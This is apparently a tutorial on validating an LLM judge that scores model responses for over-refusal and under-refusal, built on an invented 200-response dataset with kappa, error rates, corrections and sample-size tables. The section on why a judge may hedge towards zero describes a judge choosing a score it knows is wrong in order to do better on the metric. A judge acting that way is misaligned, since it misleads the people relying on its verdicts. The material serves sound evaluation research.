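| | Both fail it | Only the human fails it | Only the judge fails it | Both pass it | Total |
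|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| **Harmless prompts** | 30 | 10 | 10 | 50 | 100 |
| **Harmful prompts** | 4 | 8 | 8 | 80 | 100 |

The judge and the human gave the same code to 164 of the 200 responses. Each reported 40 over-refusals, 12 under-refusals and 148 passes, so either set of codes would give the same error rates for this model, although the human passed 18 of the 52 responses that the judge failed.

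### The pooled coefficients

All 36 disagreements are between a pass and a fail, so observed disagreement is 0.18 with any of the standard weights. The choice of weights changes only the disagreement expected by chance. At these totals, the expected rate by chance is 38.5% of responses for a pass against a fail and 2.4% for opposite errors.

| Coefficient, all 200 responses | Expected disagreement | Value | Value from knowing only the prompt class |
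|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Pass/fail kappa | 0.385 | 0.53 | 0.10 |
| Unweighted kappa | 0.409 | 0.56 | 0.15 |
| Linear kappa | 0.433 | 0.58 | 0.20 |
| Quadratic kappa | 0.481 | 0.63 | 0.28 |

Kappa rises down the table because the prompt classes already rule out opposite errors, which is the pooling effect described earlier. The last column shows the kappa two raters would get if they guessed at the same rates and knew only which prompts were harmful.

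Caban proposes minimum values for Krippendorff's alpha: 0.67 for exploratory work, 0.70 for safety scoring and 0.80 where the scores decide a deployment. With squared differences, alpha here is also 0.63, just below the lowest of these. Correcting three misses and three false alarms on harmless prompts would raise it to 0.69, which meets the exploratory minimum, even though the judge would find no more under-refusals than before.

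### Results for each prompt class

Separating the classes shows that the judge is much worse on one side of the scale.

| | Harmless prompts | Harmful prompts |
|---|---:|---:|
| Raw agreement | 80% | 84% |
| Kappa | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| AC1 | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| True failures the judge finds | 30 of 40 (75%) | 4 of 12 (33%) |
| True passes the judge fails | 10 of 60 (17%) | 8 of 88 (9%) |

Pooled quadratic kappa is 0.63, again higher than kappa in either class. Raw agreement and AC1 rank the classes in the opposite order from kappa, because the judge and the human agree on 80 passes on harmful prompts.

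Kappa on harmful prompts reveals a problem, but it doesn't show whether the judge misses failures or flags acceptable responses. The counts show both errors. Eight of the 12 responses the judge flags are acceptable, and it misses eight of the 12 it should flag.

Some of these numbers depend little on whether a judge finds under-refusals, as a comparison with a hypothetical second judge shows. The second judge gives the same codes as the first on harmless prompts but passes every response to a harmful one. In the last row of the table, any wrong label on a true under-refusal has a weight of 5, and every other wrong label has a weight of 1.

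| | Original judge | Judge that passes every response to a harmful prompt |
|---|---:|---:|
| Under-refusals found | 4 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Raw agreement, all responses | 82% | 84% |
| Pass/fail kappa, all responses | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| Unweighted kappa, all responses | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Quadratic kappa, all responses | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| AC1, harmful prompts | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Kappa, harmful prompts | 0.24 | 0.00 |
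| Cost-weighted kappa, all responses | 0.46 | 0.34 |

The judge that never finds an under-refusal scores higher than the original judge on raw agreement, AC1, pass/fail kappa and unweighted kappa, but clearly lower on cost-weighted kappa. Weighted by cost, its errors total 80 points over the 200 responses, compared with 68 for the original judge. The original judge's eight missed under-refusals account for 40 of its 68 points.

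The figure of 0.46 still depends on the choice of 5. The original judge catches four more under-refusals but raises eight more false alarms, so it is better only if a missed under-refusal is more than twice as bad as a false alarm. The figure also doesn't show which side is weak, because a judge that makes many errors on harmless prompts could get the same value.

Real validation studies have found this combination of high agreement and poor detection. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) tests whether language models can check a grammar benchmark for bad items. A panel of three models flagged 1.7% of the sentence pairs, although human judgements did not support the intended answer for 5.5%. The model panel's F1 score for finding the unsupported pairs was 0.16, compared with 0.33 for a panel of three people.

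### Report two error rates, not a mean

The reference codes have a mean of −0.14, which suggests a model that leans slightly towards caution. Suppose the developer tries two new versions.

| Version | Over-refusal rate | Under-refusal rate | Pass rate | Mean code |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Original | 40% | 12% | 74% | −0.14 |
| B | 26% | 26% | 74% | 0.00 |
| C | 20% | 6% | 87% | −0.07 |

Version B has a perfect mean of zero because its opposite errors cancel, but it gets as many responses wrong as the original and gives more than twice as much harmful help. Version C halves both error rates, though its mean is further from zero than B's.

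The mean also depends on the mix of prompts. If the test had 150 harmless prompts and 50 harmful ones, the original model's mean would be −0.27 and its pass rate 67%, with no change in its behaviour. The two error rates would stay at 40% and 12%, because each is calculated within its own class of prompts.

These rates are correct when they come from the human codes. The judge reports the same rates only because its misses and false alarms happen to balance for this model. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes a judge by two quantities: sensitivity and specificity. If a positive result here means an under-refusal, sensitivity is the share of true under-refusals that the judge finds (4/12, or 0.33), and specificity is the share of acceptable responses that it passes (80/88, or 0.91). The rate that the judge reports is then

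reported rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

For a model whose true under-refusal rate is 2%, this judge would report about 10%. For a model with a true rate of 30%, it would report about 16%. A fifteenfold difference in unsafe compliance would look like less than a twofold one. Rearranging the formula gives a corrected estimate:

true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

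The denominator is 0.24. It equals kappa on harmful prompts because the judge and the human fail the same number of responses. Kappa is therefore the share of a change in the true under-refusal rate that appears in the judge's reported rate, so when the true rate rises by ten points, the reported rate rises by only 2.4.

The correction removes the bias on average but magnifies any error in the estimated sensitivity. With only 12 true under-refusals, the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity runs from 14% to 61%. If the judge's measured rate for a new model is 16%, the implied true rate is about 14% at the top of that range and above 100% at the bottom. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* therefore calculates an interval that includes uncertainty from both the human-labelled calibration set and the test set. The correction also assumes that the judge is equally accurate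 on the new model's responses, which could easily be false if those responses are subtler.

### Combining several people's ratings

The example has one human code for each response. Most projects that can afford it collect several and combine them. On a two-sided scale, averaging a −1 and a +1 produces a pass that neither rater gave. If two raters disagree in this way on 10 of 200 responses, averaging adds five percentage points to the model's pass rate.

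*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 medical studies and found that researchers who combine several LLM judgments usually take a majority vote on categories and average numerical scores. Signed codes look like numbers, so software that follows this convention would average them. The next table uses five-point codes to show how much averaging can conceal.

| Ratings of one response | Mean, rounded | Most common code | Raters who fail it |
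|---|---:|---:|---:|
| −1, +1 | 0 | tie | 100% |
| −1, −1, +1 | 0 | −1 | 100% |
| −2, −1, 0, 0, +1 | 0 | 0 | 60% |
| −1, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 33% |

All four responses average to a pass, though only the last has a majority of passing ratings.

A majority vote fixes the second row but not the third, where three of the five raters fail the response but 0 is still the most common code because the failing votes are split among different kinds of failure. The remedy is to vote in stages. All the codes count toward the vote between pass and fail, only the failing codes count toward direction, and only the codes in the winning direction count toward severity. In the third row, this gives a fail by three votes to two and an over-refusal by two votes to one, but severity remains tied.

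Majority labels can work well when people largely agree. *SciIntBench* (2026) tests whether models help users break the norms of research integrity. Three people labelled 997 responses, and the majority label became the reference. Two model judges, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, had kappas of 0.86 and 0.87 against that reference. On the larger full set, the judges agreed with each other at 0.94, so agreement between judges would have overstated how closely they matched people. Agreement was lowest on covert prompts for both people and judges.

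Adjudication suits ties and opposite errors better than voting does. The raters, or a third person, discuss the response and settle on a code. This takes time, but it produces a reason, which a vote doesn't. If the dispute was about whether the prompt was harmful, the adjudicator can correct the prompt's class, and the correction will apply to every other response to that prompt. Projects should also keep the original ratings, because an adjudicated label doesn't show that the case was difficult.

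Some disputes have no right answer. For these, the evaluator can keep the full distribution of ratings, such as "two over-refusal, one under-refusal", and compare the judge with that. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) also recommends asking raters to mark every option that would be reasonable, instead of forcing them to choose one. In the locked-phone case, a forced choice could make a rater who would mark both 0 and +1 look identical to one who is sure of +1.

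Guerdan and colleagues tested the effect on ratings of toxic comments, using five commercial language models as judges. The judge they selected with the usual methods performed 34% worse than the one they selected after allowing for several reasonable ratings. One reason is that people and models with the same uncertainty can choose differently when they have to pick a single answer, so agreement on forced choices partly measures whether they guess the same way.

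Publishing a failure rate still requires a yes or no for each response. Guerdan and colleagues use an explicit cutoff, for example counting a response as toxic if at least half the raters would call it toxic. A refusal project could set a lower cutoff for under-refusal than for over-refusal if it wanted to act when only a minority of raters warn that a response gives harmful help. It could then check how often the judge's decisions match the raters' at each cutoff.

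Whatever the method, the evaluator has to make the same kind of comparison for the judge as for the human raters. In *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026), a judge's scores correlated better with the average of three people's ratings than those people's ratings did with each other. The likely explanation, given in the paper, is that averaging smooths out individual noise. The judge's comparison was therefore easier than the people's, so the result is not evidence that the judge was the better rater.

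### Why a judge may hedge towards zero

Distance weights can reward a judge for calling a response appropriate even when the judge is sure it is not. Suppose the judge thinks the reference label is equally likely to be −2 or +2. The table shows the judge's average penalty for each possible answer under distance weights and under the verdict-first weights from earlier.

| Judge's answer | Squared distance | Absolute distance | Exact match | Verdict-first |
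|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| −2 or +2 | 8 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| −1 or +1 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 4 |

Under squared distance, the best answer is 0, the one verdict that the judge knows to be wrong. An answer of −2 is exactly right half the time, but has a squared distance of 16 the other half. Under absolute distance, all five answers are equally good. Exact matching favours either end, and verdict-first weights favour either end strongly.

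A response that lectures the user and also leaks something dangerous can create this kind of uncertainty, as can a partial answer to a request with two plausible readings. Judges can also hedge in a milder way within one prompt class. A judge unsure whether to give 0 or −2 on a harmless prompt minimises squared distance by answering −1, so too many mild failures are another sign of hedging.

Quadratic kappa differs from average squared distance because its chance term also depends on the judge's answers. A judge that always hedges reduces its expected disagreement as well as its observed disagreement, and one that answers 0 to everything has a kappa of zero. Vaughn and Justice (2015), in *On The Direct Maximization of Quadratic Weighted Kappa*, worked out the effect for linear models. Ordinary least-squares predictions minimise squared distance, but they lie too close to the average to maximise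 kappa. Multiplying each prediction's deviation from the average reference label by 1/κ maximises kappa, where κ is the highest value the model can reach.

Suppose the reference codes average zero and the best achievable kappa is 0.5, so that the prediction that maximises kappa is double the judge's average guess. A judge that gives +2 a 60% chance and −2 a 40% chance has an average guess of 0.4. Minimising squared distance alone would round this to 0, whereas maximising kappa doubles it to 0.8, which rounds to +1. Kappa's chance term therefore reduces hedging when the judge leans one way. When the judge gives +2 and −2 equal chances, its average guess is 0, and doubling leaves it unchanged.

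If the reference codes lean to one side, with an average of −0.8 and the same kappa, the evenly torn judge's best prediction is −0.8 + 0.8/0.5 = +0.8, which rounds to +1. The judge therefore gains by reporting a mild under-refusal, even though it considers the response a severe failure of one kind or the other.

Few people train a judge directly on kappa, but many try several prompts and keep the one with the highest kappa. This is a weaker form of the same optimisation, and it can select a prompt that makes the judge hedge by scoring 0. To check for this, evaluators can compare how often the judge and the reference use 0, and run the judge several times on the same response. If it returns −2 in five runs and +2 in the other five, the average is 0, which hides that the judge is split over which of the two opposite errors the response makes.

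### Can the judge replace a human rater?

Agreement with a reference doesn't settle whether a judge is good enough, because human raters also disagree with the reference. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, address this by comparing the judge with individual people. Their procedure, the alt-test, needs at least three human raters and usually 50 to 100 items:

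1. Leave out one human rater.
2. For each item, check whether the judge or the excluded person is closer to the remaining raters.
3. Test whether the judge does at least as well as that person, with an allowance for its lower cost. The suggested allowance is 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for skilled raters and 0.2 for experts.
4. Repeat for every rater. The judge passes if it succeeds against at least half of them.

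On a refusal rubric, the definition of "closer" is critical. Calderon and colleagues offer squared error for numerical ratings and exact matching for categories, and they prove that the ideal judge under squared error always gives the mean of the human ratings. Suppose the excluded person rates a response −1 and the two remaining raters give −1 and +1. By squared error, a judge that answers 0 is closer to those two than the excluded person is, although none of the three people rated the response 0, meaning appropriate. By exact matching, the excluded person is closer, because they agree with one of the two raters and the judge agrees with neither. Calderon and colleagues allow other scoring functions, so a project could use its own disagreement weights.

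When failures are rare, a judge can also pass the test by always giving the top score. This would happen on one task where people gave the top score 89% of the time, because the judge would tie with the excluded person on nearly every item. The example is similarly uneven, with 88% of responses to harmful prompts passing. Calderon and colleagues suggest giving more weight to items with rare labels, so that each category counts equally.

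*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) drops the requirement that the same people rate every item. The test repeatedly draws a sample of items and three human ratings for each, replaces one of the three with the judge's rating, and recalculates Krippendorff's alpha. The judge passes if the mixed panel's disagreement is reliably no more than 10% above that of the all-human panel. In the paper's experiments, judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations of judge and dataset, or 95 with each judge's best prompt.

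Because alpha corrects for chance, this test is harder for a judge that passes every response. Suppose three people each fail 12% of the responses to harmful prompts, with an alpha of 0.50. Replacing one of them with a judge that passes everything would cut alpha to about 0.22, below the test's minimum of 0.45. The test still needs a suitable difference function and a separate run for each prompt class.

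Passing means only that the judge is about as good as another person from the same pool. Omar and colleagues found that a random judge could pass when human agreement was below 0.1, so they recommend the test only when agreement is at least 0.2. The invented dataset has one human code per response, which is too few for either test. If the human coder is an expert, Calderon and colleagues have a variant that compares how closely the judge and a non-expert match the expert's labels.

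### Intervals and sample size

Each statistic reported for the judge needs a confidence interval, which the evaluator can get by bootstrapping. The evaluator draws prompts at random from the dataset, with replacement, until the sample has as many prompts as the original, and includes all the responses and ratings for each prompt drawn. The evaluator then recalculates the statistic on the new sample, repeats the process a few thousand times, and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. Harmless and harmful prompts should be drawn separately so that the number of each stays fixed. To compare two judges, the evaluator calculates the statistic for both on each sample and takes the difference.

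Prompts are the right unit to resample because responses to the same prompt tend to succeed or fail together. If the 100 responses to harmful prompts came from four models answering the same 25 prompts, they would contain less information than responses to 100 different prompts. If all four models received identical ratings on each prompt, the true interval would be twice as wide as the one from a bootstrap over responses.

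With one response per prompt, the usual large-sample formulas give a rough idea of the intervals.

| | Value | 95% interval |
|---|---:|---:|
| Quadratic kappa, all responses | 0.63 | 0.52 to 0.73 |
| Kappa, harmless prompts | 0.58 | 0.42 to 0.75 |
| Kappa, harmful prompts | 0.24 | −0.02 to 0.51 |
| Over-refusals found | 75% | 60% to 86% |
| Under-refusals found | 33% | 14% to 61% |

The pooled kappa is a poor measure of agreement on under-refusals, although it could look the most trustworthy of the three kappas because it has the narrowest interval. That interval shows only how precisely the pooled kappa is estimated. On harmful prompts, the data are compatible with a judge that does no better than chance.

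The bootstrap can't make up for failures that the dataset lacks. If a sample of 100 responses contained only two under-refusals, about 13% of the bootstrap samples would contain none, and sensitivity would be undefined in those. Jarmak similarly warns that if 2% of the items a judge will face are defective, a random sample of 100 contains about two defects, and missing one changes the measured detection rate by 50 points.

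The number of true failures on each side is therefore a better planning target than the number of responses. The next table shows how many failures an evaluator needs to estimate the share of them that a judge finds, assuming that share is 50%, the least favourable case.

| Margin of error | True failures needed on each side | Responses if 40% fail | Responses if 12% fail |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ±20 points | 24 | 60 | 200 |
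| ±15 points | 43 | 108 | 358 |
| ±10 points | 96 | 240 | 800 |

General advice on sample size can fall short of this. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends at least 30 human labels for each condition. At the rate in the example, 30 responses to harmful prompts would contain only three or four under-refusals. Omar and colleagues find that about 100 items are often enough for their test, but it measures whether a judge can match human agreement, not how many rare failures the judge catches.

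Evaluators can find more failures by having people label a larger share of the responses the judge flags than of those it passes. Suppose the judge has coded 5,000 responses to harmful prompts, flagging 600 and passing 4,400, and people label 100 from each group. If the judge is as accurate as in the example, they will find about 33 true under-refusals among the flagged responses and nine among the passed ones. Each labelled response represents six responses in the flagged group and 44 in the passed group, so the judge catches an estimated 198 of 594 under-refusals, or 33%. Without this weighting, the estimate would wrongly be 33 of 42, or 79%. Labelling only the flagged responses would reveal none of the under-refusals the judge missed.

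A study can also combine human and judge labels. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) treats the human rating as the quantity of interest and the judge's rating as a cheap auxiliary measurement. It notes that validation studies often use convenience samples and seldom justify their size, and it gives formulas for choosing in advance how many of each rating to collect. The basic method estimates an error rate from the judge's labels on every response, then corrects that estimate using the judge's errors on the subset that people also labelled.

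How much this saves depends on the squared correlation between judge and human. If judge labels are practically free, n human labels can be worth up to n / (1 − squared correlation). In the example, the squared correlation is 0.34 on harmless prompts and 0.06 on harmful ones, so 100 human labels are worth at most about 152 on harmless prompts and 106 on harmful ones. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* sets 0.2 as the minimum squared correlation for using a judge. The pooled signed codes would pass with 0.39, but when the correlation is calculated by class, the judge clearly fails on harmful prompts.

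That guide also recommends tuning the judge on responses outside the human-labelled validation sample. Otherwise the results will make the judge look better than it is, because its prompt already reflects the human labels.

### A reporting template

Of the 55 papers that Caban surveyed, 26 reported no chance-corrected agreement statistic. A refusal evaluation can report what a reader needs in a short table next to the full counts. The table's right-hand column gives the entries for the invented dataset.

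| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Use of the ratings | Publish over-refusal and under-refusal rates |
| Prompts | 100 harmless and 100 harmful; one response each; classes fixed before rating |
| Reference labels | One human code per response; no adjudication |
| Main measure, chosen in advance | Share of true failures found on each side |
| Over-refusal rate (human codes) | 40% (31% to 50%) |
| Under-refusal rate (human codes) | 12% (7% to 20%) |
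| Over-refusals the judge finds | 30 of 40 (60% to 86%); 10 false alarms |
| Under-refusals the judge finds | 4 of 12 (14% to 61%); 8 false alarms |
| Kappa by class | Harmless 0.58 (0.42 to 0.75); harmful 0.24 (−0.02 to 0.51) |
| Opposite errors | None among 34 shared failures; the prompt classes rule them out |
| Cost-weighted kappa | 0.46, with wrong labels on true under-refusals costing 5 and all others 1 |
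| Decision | Use the judge for over-refusals, with a correction for its errors; have people rate all responses to harmful prompts |
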